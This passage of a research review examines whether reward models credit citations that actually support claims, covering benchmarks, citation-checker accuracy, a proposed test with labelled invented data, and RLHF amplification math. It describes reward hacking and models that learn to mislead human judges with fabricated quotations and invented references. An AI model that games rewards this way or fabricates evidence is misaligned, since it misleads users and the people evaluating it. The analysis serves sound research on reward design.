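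The results for years are also hard to explain if the judges were checking validity. A future publication date is impossible, so a judge looking for fake references should penalise it most. All four judges penalised wrong past years more than future ones, by 2.7 to 9.2 points. Perhaps the past years made the references look outdated or clashed with modern titles, while the future years looked recent. Hou and colleagues leave open how far the judges rely on whether citations are valid. Adding a neutral edit, such as reformatting the list, would help show how much preferences move when nothing important changes. The experiment also included no reward model, since even Skywork-Critic gives its verdict in words.

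### Benchmarks that supply the documents

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to test reward models that are given source text. Their benchmark, *RAG-RewardBench*, has 1,485 pairs of answers, each with the documents that a search system retrieved for the question. One subset covers citations, including missing and excessive ones.

LLM judges chose the preferred answers. In the citation subset, four judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on clarity, accuracy, and how appropriate, correct and precise its citations were. Jin and colleagues dropped questions on which the judges disagreed, averaged the scores, and paired answers whose averages differed by 1 to 2 points. A graduate-level annotator then labelled 50 pairs from each subset. The annotator's labels correlated with the benchmark's at 0.78 for citations and 0.84 on average.

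Accuracy on the citation subset was about 10 points lower than on general helpfulness. Among the reward models, InternLM2-20B-Reward chose the preferred answer 69% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-v0.2 57% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The model with the best overall score, an LLM judge, reached 68% on this subset. But the two answers in a pair come from different language models and can differ in every respect, and the label reflects clarity and accuracy as well as citation quality. A reward model could therefore beat chance by preferring clear writing, without comparing any citation with its source.

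A criterion called "attribution" may measure only whether an answer refers to its sources. In *RAG-Reward*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini compare answers on four criteria. It judged attribution by whether an answer refers explicitly to the retrieved text, and hallucination, a separate criterion, by whether the answer stays within that text. It then combined all four criteria into one preference, and human annotators agreed with these preferences 81% of the time. The best existing reward model matched 76% of them, but that figure doesn't show which criterion the reward model was responding to.

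*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark of 2,000 response pairs split into eight groups to test criteria separately. Two groups test faithfulness, meaning that the supplied documents support everything in the answer. Some of these pairs come from earlier human annotations. For others, a language model wrote an unfaithful alternative to a correct answer. Two more groups pair an answer with a refusal, and the documents contain the answer in only one of them.

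Xu and colleagues tested only LLM judges. Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) ran reward models on the benchmark for *RAGferee* and trained several of their own on 4,000 pairs of answers with documents. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each reward model made the choice described. The last row shows one of the models they trained.

| Reward model | Answer over refusal, documents contain the answer | Answer over refusal, documents lack it | Faithful answer to a question | Faithful summary |
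|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-2 7B | 79 | 88 | 71 | 68 |
| InternLM-2 20B | 84 | 69 | 75 | 67 |
| Skywork-v0.2 8B | 93 | 92 | 73 | 63 |
| Skywork-v0.2 27B | 89 | 77 | 77 | 61 |
| Mistral-Nemo-RAGferee 12B | 92 | 17 | 83 | 69 |

The first four models picked the faithful answer more often than chance, so they respond to support or to something correlated with it. A language model wrote the unfaithful answers, which may differ from the faithful ones in other ways. The choices between answers and refusals are more concerning, because Skywork's 8B model preferred the answer almost equally often whether or not the documents contained it. The two groups of cases use different questions, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a model that gave much weight to the evidence should still show a large gap between them, as the RAGferee model does.

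Coman and colleagues also trained their models on the same kind of pairs without the documents, and overall accuracy fell from 70–75% to 52–57%. The documents therefore provide information that the preference pairs alone don't. But this compares models with different training, and a support test should compare one model's scores for different sources.

A legal benchmark by Franzone and colleagues controls the evidence more closely. It uses 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with ten passages. In half of the versions, one passage supports the reference answer. In the others, the researchers removed that passage and excluded everything else from the same part of the source, so that no related passage could supply the evidence indirectly. They kept the number of passages at ten, which roughly controls for length. However, language models wrote new answers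 for each version, so the answers changed along with the evidence. The benchmark measures which of two answers a reward model prefers, but not how far one answer's score falls when its evidence is removed.

### How accurate automatic checkers are

A support test needs labels that record which sources support which claims. Because labelling by hand is slow, researchers often ask an LLM judge to read each source and decide. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured how often such checkers are wrong in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*

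The researchers started with a cited report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, and altered about 60% of its cited claims. The 19 kinds of alteration included wrong dates, reversed causes, exaggerations and links to pages on the wrong topic. Six LLM judges labelled the 624 pairs of claims and citations. A human reviewer checked every label and settled the 115 cases where the judges disagreed about support. Only 18% of the citations supported their claims, so many of the unaltered claims must have lacked support too.

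Eight checkers then judged the same pairs. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 18% of the supporting citations, and GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rejected 47%. Their other published scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 14% of the bad citations and GPT-OSS-120B about 2%. The two have nearly the same F1 (0.67 and 0.65), a measure that combines both kinds of error into one number, so F1 alone does not show that GPT-5.4-mini is lenient and GPT-OSS-120B is strict.

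Leung and colleagues conclude that the checkers' main fault is rejecting good citations, since they caught about 86% of even the subtlest alterations. That rate may overstate how well they check support, because most of the alterations made the claim false as well as unsupported. One altered claim is that a Taylor series is a finite sum, which a capable model can reject without reading the cited textbook. The support effect depends on a harder case, a true claim whose source doesn't establish it.

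Other studies report agreement as kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In *FACTUM* (2026), a study of citation errors, an LLM judge reached an average kappa of 0.68 with two human assessors on 100 decisions, and the assessors reached 0.71 with each other. *GANDR* (2026), on legal answers, reports a kappa of only 0.275. Its checker chose between four verdicts and exactly matched the law-trained annotators 46% of the time, though the checker and annotators often agreed that a claim lacked full support and differed only on which verdict to give it.

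Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Franzone and colleagues found that four LLM judges agreed on faithfulness 84% of the time. But the judges rated 86% of the answers as fully supported, so chance alone would produce 75% agreement, and kappa was 0.38. These kappa values therefore can't be used to rank the checkers, but they are low enough that a tester should have people confirm the labels.

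A support label should require evidence for the claim, because a label that only rules out contradiction would let an irrelevant page pass. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a checker that counted an answer as faithful unless it contradicted the supplied text. Answers written without any documents scored 0.978, while answers based on documents scored about 0.90, because the answers without documents had no text to contradict.

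### A full test

A test of a reward model has to keep the prompt fixed, because training allows all the scores for a prompt to shift together by any amount. If the prompt includes the source text, replacing the source makes the two scores incomparable. One solution is to include all the sources in every prompt and change only the source number that the answer cites.

1. Choose claims that a reader could reasonably doubt. For each one, find three passages of similar length with equally plausible titles. One should establish the claim, one should cover the same subject without establishing it, and one should contradict it. Two people label the passages independently, and the tester drops any on which they disagree.
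2. Put the question and the three passages in the prompt, numbered in random order. Write at least two answers to each question, and make four versions of each. One version has no citation and the others each cite one of the passages, so the three cited versions differ by a single digit.
3. Score every version with the full passages in the prompt. Then remove the passages, leave their titles, and score every version again.
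4. For each answer, calculate the presence effect and the support effect, using the irrelevant source as the non-supporting one. Report the contradicting source separately.
5. Subtract the support effect in the titles-only run from the one in the full run. What remains is the part that depends on the text of the passages.
6. Average the results for each question before calculating a confidence interval across questions. Answers to the same question share their passages, so they are not independent evidence.

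The irrelevant passage should be on topic because an obvious mismatch is easier to detect. In their benchmark for search agents, Zhao and colleagues likewise distinguish off-topic citations from relevant ones that provide too little support. A tester could add an off-topic passage as a fifth version.

The differences in step 4 should keep their plus or minus signs, because an average of absolute values would be above zero even if the scores only fluctuated at random. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measure similar paired changes in *DynaCF*, a method for training reward models to rely less on superficial features. For each edit to a preferred answer, they record the absolute change in its lead over the rejected answer and whether the preference flips. Absolute values suit their purpose of finding unstable scores.

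This design tests whether the reward model connects each citation with the right passage. A model could check the answer against all the passages together without using the citation numbers, and it would then show no support effect in this test. To detect such checking, the tester can replace the supporting passage in the prompt with another irrelevant one and score a fixed refusal, such as "The sources do not say," alongside the answer. If the model does check the answer against the passages, the answer's lead over the refusal should shrink. Each lead is the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so any shift that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

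### An invented example

The following data are invented. A tester has six questions with two answers each, and the table gives the average score for each question.

| Question | No citation | Irrelevant source | Supporting source | Contradicting source | Support effect | Support effect, titles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
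| 3 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.87 | 1.47 | 1.77 | 1.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The presence effect is 1.47 − 0.87 = 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.75. The support effect is 0.30, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.52. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a support effect of 0.30 means the answer with the supporting citation would beat the one with the irrelevant citation 57% of the time.

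A third of the support effect, 0.10, appears when the model is given only the titles. The passages account for the other 0.20, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.38. This reward model seems to make some use of the source text, but adding a useless citation still raises the reward twice as much as replacing a useless citation with a good one.

Treating the 12 answers as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. If both answers to each question gave the same difference, the second answers would add no information, yet the interval for the support effect would shrink to between 0.17 and 0.43. With this much variation between questions, it would take about 70 questions to estimate the effect to within 0.05. A tester needs that kind of precision to rule out a substantial effect before calling a model support-insensitive.

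Suppose someone rereads all the passages and finds that the "irrelevant" source for question 4 establishes the claim. That question then compared two supporting sources, which explains its difference of zero. Without question 4, the average support effect rises from 0.30 to 0.36. The recheck has to cover every passage, because rechecking only the questions with disappointing results would push the estimate upwards.

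In general, let a be the share of sources labelled as supporting that don't support the claim, and b the share of sources labelled as irrelevant that do. If these errors are unrelated to the size of the effect, then

measured effect = true effect × (1 − a − b).

In the example, a is 0 and b is one in six, so a true effect of 0.36 becomes 0.30. Automatic labels can shrink the effect more. If half of the candidate sources supported their claims, the error rates from Leung and colleagues' benchmark would make a about 15% and b about 18% for GPT-5.4-mini, and about 4% and 32% for GPT-OSS-120B. An effect of 0.36 would shrink to 0.24 with GPT-5.4-mini, the more lenient checker, and to 0.23 with GPT-OSS-120B, the stricter one. A tester who relied on either could underestimate how sensitive a reward model is to support.

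### Which parts researchers have run

Researchers have already applied parts of this test to reward models. Liu and colleagues measured paired score changes in models built on Qwen3, but their edits changed only superficial features of each answer, such as formatting, wordiness and tone. Jin, Coman and their colleagues gave reward models the source documents and had them choose between different answers. Franzone and colleagues did the same with a sample of ContextualJudgeBench. Skywork's 8B reward model picked the faithful answer to a question 66% of the time and the faithful summary 60%, but when the documents lacked the answer, it correctly preferred a refusal only 2% of the time.

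The central step is to have a reward model score the same answer with a cited source that supports it and then with one that doesn't. No published study appears to have done this. The legal benchmark would be a convenient place to start because it already has matching sets of passages with and without the evidence. A tester could take an answer based on the supporting passage and measure how much its score advantage over a fixed refusal shrinks when that passage is missing.

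## What training against a support-insensitive reward does

Training a policy against a reward model can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour. If adding any citation raises the score much more than choosing one that supports the claim, the policy learns mainly to add citations, and many of them won't support their claims.

### How optimization enlarges a small preference

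The derivation of DPO used the policy that best balances reward against drift from the starting model. That policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

For two answers A and B to the same prompt, this means that

π(A|x) / π(B|x) = [π₀(A|x) / π₀(B|x)] · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

Training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by e raised to the score difference divided by β. In the illustrative scores for George Harrison's age, citing a guide to tuning a guitar raised an uncited answer's score by 0.6, and replacing the guide with an encyclopedia entry raised it by another 0.1. With β = 0.1, the first difference multiplies the odds by e⁶, or about 400, and the second by e, or about 2.7.

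Suppose the starting model gives no citation 90% of the time, an unsupported one 9% of the time and a supporting one 1% of the time. The table shows how the best policy changes as the drift penalty weakens.

| β | No citation | Unsupported citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 83% | 15% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 75% | 23% |
| 0.03 | Almost 0% | 24% | 76% |

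At β = 0.1, three answers in four have an unsupported citation, even though a supporting one scores higher. Unsupported citations earn reward with less drift from the starting model, which already produces them nine times as often as supporting ones. Making the two equally common would add β ln 9, or 0.22, to the drift penalty per supported answer, which is more than the 0.1 of extra reward.

With a very weak penalty, even a small support effect makes most citations support their claims at the optimum, as the last row shows. If the support effect were zero, only one citation in ten would support its claim at any β, as in the starting model. Real runs may also stop well before the optimum. A policy learns only from the answers it samples, so the rare supporting citations may get little reinforcement before the policy learns to produce mostly non-supporting ones.

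Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, but the theorem applies to any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't. If p is the behaviour's frequency in the starting model, training changes that frequency by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's answers that show the behaviour, m₀ is the average over the rest, and Z is the average over all of them. The change is zero if p is zero, because optimization in this idealised form only reweights answers that the starting model can already give.

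Because the formula averages exponentials, a few high-scoring answers can outweigh many low-scoring ones. If half of all unsupported citations lower the score by 0.6 because they look irrelevant, and the other half raise it by 0.6, the average presence effect is zero. But at β = 0.1 the average of the exponentials is about 200 times the value for an uncited answer, so training would still make unsupported citations far more common, and nearly all of them would be the plausible ones that raise the score.

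Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling N answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. Shapira and colleagues show that this *best-of-N* selection amplifies behaviour in a similar way. With the table's starting frequencies and N = 16, the selected answer would have an unsupported citation 67% of the time and a supporting one 15% of the time.

The drift penalty doesn't always prevent a policy from exploiting such errors. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), on training models to stay faithful to retrieved text, cites a 2024 result by Kwa and colleagues that the penalty fails to do so when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are rare but still frequent enough to matter.

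### Training on a count of citations

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, against a reward designed to ignore whether claims are supported. The reward scored answers to legal questions on the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. The questions came from 16 yes-or-no tasks in the LegalBench collection.

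On 320 test questions, the average number of citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer, and length rose from 107 to 193 words. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because answers never reached a verdict. The reward kept increasing with length beyond the 256-token limit on an answer, so the model filled the available space and was cut off before the final line, where the yes or no belonged. The trained model gave only about 35 verdicts, of which 66% were right, compared with 56% before training.

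Citations had the largest weight in the reward, yet length changed much more consistently. One possible reason is that the starting model rarely cited anything. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt (eight in this run) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. At most 5.6% of the starting model's answers contained a citation, so about two groups in three would have had no answer with a citation to reinforce, whereas every group contained longer and shorter answers.

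Sahoo and Shenk also checked whether the citations were well formed, for example whether the volume and page number were possible for that series of law reports. Every case name they extracted after training passed. They did not look the cases up, so the run shows that rewarding citations produces more of them, but not how many were real or supported anything. The reward was also a hand-written formula, not a reward model trained on human preferences.

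### More convincing, but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested rewards closer to those in ordinary use in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In their main task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it against two reward models in turn. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and the other on people's judgments of arguments about such passages. In a second task, the model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed two simple tests.

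People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long. Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely improved.

| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
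| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model invented evidence both before and after training, but its inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before training and became more convincing afterwards. In one example about open-access journals, the trained model defended a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and a judge cited those figures as a reason to agree. The model also selected real fragments of the passage that seemed to favour a wrong answer, which could mislead even judges who checked them against the text.

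As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on a reward for actual correctness. Correctness improved, and the wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the misleading outputs.

Researchers who later examined the published code found serious problems in the question-answering experiments. The policy received only about the first 482 tokens of each passage, which usually wasn't enough to answer the question, so it often had to guess. During training, both reward models received the question, the two options and the argument but not the passage, so they couldn't distinguish invented quotations from real ones.

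The same researchers repeated the Chatbot Arena version, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer policy that could handle longer texts, and added step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy then rose along with the reward. When they removed the passage but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, though it did not fall during training as it had in their rerun of the original setup. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retest the other two settings.

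In reply, members of the original team said that truncated input is common in popular training software. They said they had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate people who lack the time to check a long document. They still considered the result a demonstration of unintended deception but accepted that others might classify it differently.

The critique greatly weakens the result as evidence about RLHF in general. But reward models that score citations normally don't see the source, so that part of the setup is realistic. Withholding the source from the policy is less realistic, because a chatbot that searches the web does receive the pages it cites. Neither team ran the most informative version of the experiment, which would give the source passage to the policy but not to the reward model.

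### Made-up citations before and after training

Released models provide evidence on a larger scale. Naboulsi, whose regression on surface features of citations favoured post-trained answers, also measured how often models at different stages of training make up citations. Naboulsi published the hypotheses and planned analysis before querying any model.

The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine. Each field has 100 questions about well-known works, 100 about real but obscure works, typically with 2 to 49 citations, and 100 that have no correct citation. Naboulsi checked the last group by searching four databases for similar titles.

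Twelve model versions answered every question. They come from three series, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3 and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Each series includes the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, one after DPO and the final release. Every model received each question with four prompts:

- a neutral one with no further instruction;
- one asking for at least two academic citations;
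- one saying that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation;
- one asking for a thorough answer of several paragraphs, with no mention of sources.

The 43,200 answers contained 40,840 citations. Software looked for each one in five databases of research papers and court cases. An LLM judge with web search then examined the 31,980 that the databases had not confirmed. A citation with the wrong year or journal still counted as real, but one that paired a real title with another work's authors counted as fabricated. After a check found that only 12 of 20 database-confirmed citations were correctly labelled, Naboulsi had the judge examine 6,852 of the confirmed citations too.

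In a sample of 150 citations that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the whole procedure caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated, so the absolute rates are rough. The study also measures only the most obvious kind of unsupported citation, one to a work that doesn't exist. The plan included a category for real works that don't support the claim, but the judge never used it.

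The next table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

| Models | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

Without the re-examined citations, the post-trained rate rises less, from 31.7% to 57.2%, but the pattern is the same. The pattern also holds in all three fields.

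Longer answers leave more room for mistakes, but length alone can't explain the increase in fabrication when a prompt asks for citations. The prompt for a thorough answer, which tests the effect of length, led to fabrication in about 45% of post-trained answers, 28 points below the prompt that asked for citations (13 points without the re-examination).

The number of citations explains a good part of it. An answer counts as fabricated if any of its citations is, so asking for two gives a model more chances to fail. If each citation had an independent 50% chance of being invented, 50% of answers with one citation would count as fabricated, and 75% of answers with two. In a later analysis with three more models, adjusting for the number of citations reduced the difference between base and post-trained models' responses to the request from an odds ratio of 6.75 to 2.28. The adjusted figure is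 hard to interpret because the request has its effect partly by making models produce more citations.

Base models seldom cite anything, and an answer without citations counts as free of fabrication, so their low rate is not a sign of honesty. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B, one of the three models added later, does cite heavily, and its fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72% when the prompt asked for citations. Naboulsi could not explain why it behaved like a post-trained model. With all 15 models included, the rate for post-trained models still rises by about 40 points, while the average for base models falls by less than 2.

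### When the increase happens

Comparing successive versions of the same model shows which stage of training adds the most citations. The first three columns of figures give the share of answers with a citation across all four prompts. The last column gives the odds that an answer contains a fabricated citation, relative to the base models.

| Stage | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 2 13B | Odds of fabrication |
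|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% | 19% | 5% | 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62% | 67% | 55% | 10 |
| DPO | 80% | 84% | 76% | 17 |
| Final | 80% | 84% | 76% | 17 |

The largest increase comes at supervised fine-tuning, before any preference reward is used. A biased reward could still have contributed indirectly if other models trained on one wrote some of the example answers. But people also write answers with references, and a model that learns to write references without the knowledge behind them will invent some.

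A preference for citations could act directly at the DPO stage, where the odds of fabrication rise by a further factor of about 1.7 and the odds that an answer contains any citation rise by a factor of about 2.5 in each series. If β were 0.1 and training reached the optimum, a score difference of only 0.09 would be enough to do this, which corresponds to judges choosing the cited answer 52% of the time. The final stage barely changes these odds.

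On questions about obscure works, the estimated fabrication rate rises from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final versions. Naboulsi had predicted that the rate would rise fastest on these questions. Naboulsi reasoned that a model can't recall the right citation for either an obscure work or a nonexistent one, so a difference between them would point to incentives rather than missing knowledge. The prediction failed, as the increase in odds per stage was only 1.09 times as large for obscure works as for well-known ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). With 15 models the ratio was 0.93, slightly opposite to the prediction.

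This failure is weaker evidence against a biased reward than it may seem. A reward that credits citations without checking them gives the same credit whether the right source is famous, obscure or nonexistent, so training against it would raise fabrication generally rather than mainly on obscure works. Several other explanations also predict a general rise.

### Reward or obedience?

The main rival explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions. A model trained this way supplies two citations when asked for two, and makes them up if it has no search tool and can't recall suitable works. This can happen without any reward for citations. The neutral prompt doesn't rule out this explanation, because the questions themselves can call for a citation. Across all the models, the prompt that permitted uncertainty reduced the share of answers with a citation from 68% to 32%,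 which fits this explanation well.

Lack of knowledge must play some part, but the models may have more information about which citations are real than their answers reflect. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Tülu 3 8B as the model processed its own citations. On questions the classifier had not seen, it rated a fabricated citation as more likely to be fake than a real one 89% of the time. This suggests that a reward for real citations would have a usable signal to reinforce, though it doesn't show that the model knows which citations are fake.

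Naboulsi concludes that fabricated citations may be a form of reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on a proxy while doing worse at the real goal, but that the study doesn't prove it. A convincing experiment would have to change only the reward. Researchers could start from one fine-tuned model that already cites some of the time and train three policies on the same prompts. The first would receive no reward for citations, the second a fixed bonus for any citation, and the third the same bonus only for citations that support their claims.

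If the reward matters, the second policy should produce more unsupported citations than the first, even on questions that don't ask for sources, and the gap should widen as the bonus grows. The third should have a larger share of citations that support their claims, not merely fewer citations. If all three invented citations equally often when asked for sources, obedience to the request would be the better explanation. Each version would need several training runs, because even runs with the same reward can produce policies that behave differently.

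### Training runs that come close

No published experiment appears to make this full comparison, but several cover parts of it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, studied three search agents whose developers had rewarded them for correct final answers. All three started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so it serves as the baseline.

Khan and Bhuyan gave each model a question with five passages and had it cite one passage per sentence. They then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one case, the baseline model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still available.

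The baseline switched to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Two of the agents did about as well as the baseline, and the third did slightly worse. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so a smaller improvement remains possible. The optimization formula predicts roughly this result, because a reward that is no higher for good citations than for bad ones creates no direct incentive to change the ratio of good to bad.

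*MCite-RL* (2026) reports what happened when citation rewards were removed from the training of a model that cites evidence by marking regions of page images. Without any rewards for marking the right regions, citation precision fell from 36% to 21%, and answer accuracy fell from 60% to 54%. When only the rewards for the final citations were removed, the model learned to mark very large regions, which satisfied the remaining reward for covering the evidence, and citation quality dropped to 13%. If that figure is comparable to the precision figures, a badly designed citation reward led to worse citations than no citation reward.

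The evidence from *DR Tulu* is less clear. Over the full course of reinforcement learning, the model's citation precision rose from 65% to 91%, and its recall, which reflects how many claims have adequate support, rose from 52% to 72%. To isolate the effect of the citation reward, the researchers split one run at step 650 and continued it to step 1,300 with and without that reward. They list citation precision and recall for only one of the four benchmarks, on which the two versions scored 86.4 and 86.7. But both versions had trained with the citation reward for the first 650 steps, and both continued to earn other rewards for the quality of their answers. The comparison therefore shows that the model could do without the citation reward after step 650, but not whether it needed the reward before then.

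Even a reward for well-sourced answers might lead a model to invent references when no sources are available. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a project on research-level mathematics, compared open models from 2025 with their 2026 successors in the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families. The newer models cited far more, and the number of invented references per answer rose in all four pairs, several-fold in three. The researchers suspect that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, and that the models keep citing when the tools are missing. They did not test this, and the generations differ in many other ways. An experiment on citation rewards should therefore also include questions that the trained model must answer without a search tool.

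## Rewards that read the cited sources

A reward can depend on whether a source supports a claim only if its input includes the source's text. Since 2021, developers have supplied that text in two ways. Early systems showed human raters a quotation next to each answer. More recent ones have a language model read the cited passages and compute a score during policy training.

### Raters who saw the evidence

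OpenAI's 2021 system WebGPT ran its own web searches, collected passages and wrote an answer from them. Its raters saw the passages quoted from the cited pages. A year later, DeepMind's GopherCite had the simpler task of making a claim and supporting it with one quotation. Menick and colleagues let the model quote only text that appeared in a retrieved page. This prevented it from making up quotations, but it could still choose irrelevant ones.

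For each pair of answers, the raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply, whether its quotation was enough to support it, and which answer was better. Menick and colleagues used only raters who had matched the researchers' preferences on 85% of a test set, and collected 33,242 rated pairs.

The reward model received the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the rest of the document, because the raters hadn't seen that either. Its loss had two equal parts:

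loss = ½ × (loss for predicting the preferred answer) + ½ × (loss for predicting whether an answer is both plausible and supported).

The second part of the loss adds information about support that ordinary preference comparisons lack. But it trains a separate output of the same network, so it affects the reward only indirectly, by making the network more likely to represent support.

On 115 factual questions, raters found 50% of the fine-tuned model's first answers both plausible and supported. When the reward model picked the best of 64 candidates, the figure rose to 80%. About 90% of the answers to these questions were plausible, so most of the improvement must have come from better support. On 121 questions that called for an explanation, selecting answers this way raised the figure from 36% to 58%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 67%. The reward model's scores could also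 be used to identify weak answers. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions whose answers scored lowest, more than 90% of its remaining factual answers and more than 80% of its explanations met both criteria.

GopherCite is good evidence that a reward model trained on human judgments can learn to reward supported claims when both the raters and the model have access to the evidence. It doesn't show how much support alone affects the reward, because the 64 candidates differed in their claims as well as their quotations.

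Menick and colleagues named several limits. A source can be wrong. A single quotation can't support a claim that needs several pieces of evidence. A model can quote one study and leave out the failed attempts to replicate it, or present one side of a dispute as settled. Some claims can't be supported by any short quotation. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher", for example, a system would have to list every president's occupations.

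The system was also no more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

### Calculating a citation reward

Human raters are too slow to check every answer a policy writes during training. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent on 71,680 sampled reports and used an LLM judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to check the citations. They adapted the method from *DR Tulu*.

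1. Software splits the report into claims. Text inside a citation tag is a cited claim, and the remaining text is treated as uncited claims.
2. For each cited claim, the software looks up the retrieved passages that the tag names.
3. The judge gives the claim a recall score of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. An uncited claim gets 0 if it needs a source and 1 if it doesn't.
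4. The judge gives the claim a precision score of 1 if the passages contain relevant information and 0 otherwise. Uncited claims get 1, since they have no irrelevant citation.
5. The two scores combine into F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision), and the software averages F1 over all the claims.

The result goes into the citation reward together with a score for layout:

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × layout,

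layout = Q × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n).

Q is the share of citations that point to a passage the agent retrieved, multiplied by the share of cited claims that aren't trivially short. The term d measures how evenly the citations spread through the report, and n is the number of different valid citations divided by six, capped at 1.

The citation reward makes up 20% of the total. Half of the total comes from a rubric, a list of points the report should cover. Another 20% depends on following the required output format, and 10% on making enough searches.

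We can calculate a presence effect and a support effect directly from these formulas. Suppose a report has six claims that all need a source, and we compare three versions of it. The first has no citations, the second has six well-spaced citations to retrieved passages that don't support the claims, and the third has six citations that do support them. The output-format reward also includes a bonus for having any citations, worth 0.04 of the total.

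| Version | Average F1 | Layout | Citation reward | Contribution to total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six unsupportive citations | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Six supporting citations | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.24 |

The presence effect and the support effect are both 0.12. This is much better than a reward with no support effect, but a citation that doesn't support its claim still raises the reward half as much as one that does. Zhu and colleagues trained without a drift penalty, so the policy should eventually cite supporting passages wherever it can find them. The presence effect matters most when the agent finds no supporting passage, because citing an unsupportive one still gets a higher reward than citing nothing. The passage does have to be a real one from the agent's searches, since an invented reference lowers Q.

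The reward also gives substantial credit for partial support. The judge is instructed to count a claim as partly supported when the passage backs more than half of it, even if the passage contradicts a small part of the rest. A claim with a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1 has an F1 of 0.67, so a claim with one wrong detail can keep two-thirds of its credit.

Zhu and colleagues measured citations on a benchmark of scientific questions. The table shows the results before training, after supervised fine-tuning on 200 example reports, and after reinforcement learning.

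| Stage | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 83.9% | 61.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 72.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the 200 examples, before the citation reward had any effect. Reinforcement learning added another 8 points of precision and 11 of recall, but the rubric and the other rewards were active at the same time, so that gain can't all be attributed to the citation reward.

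### Tying citations to a correct answer

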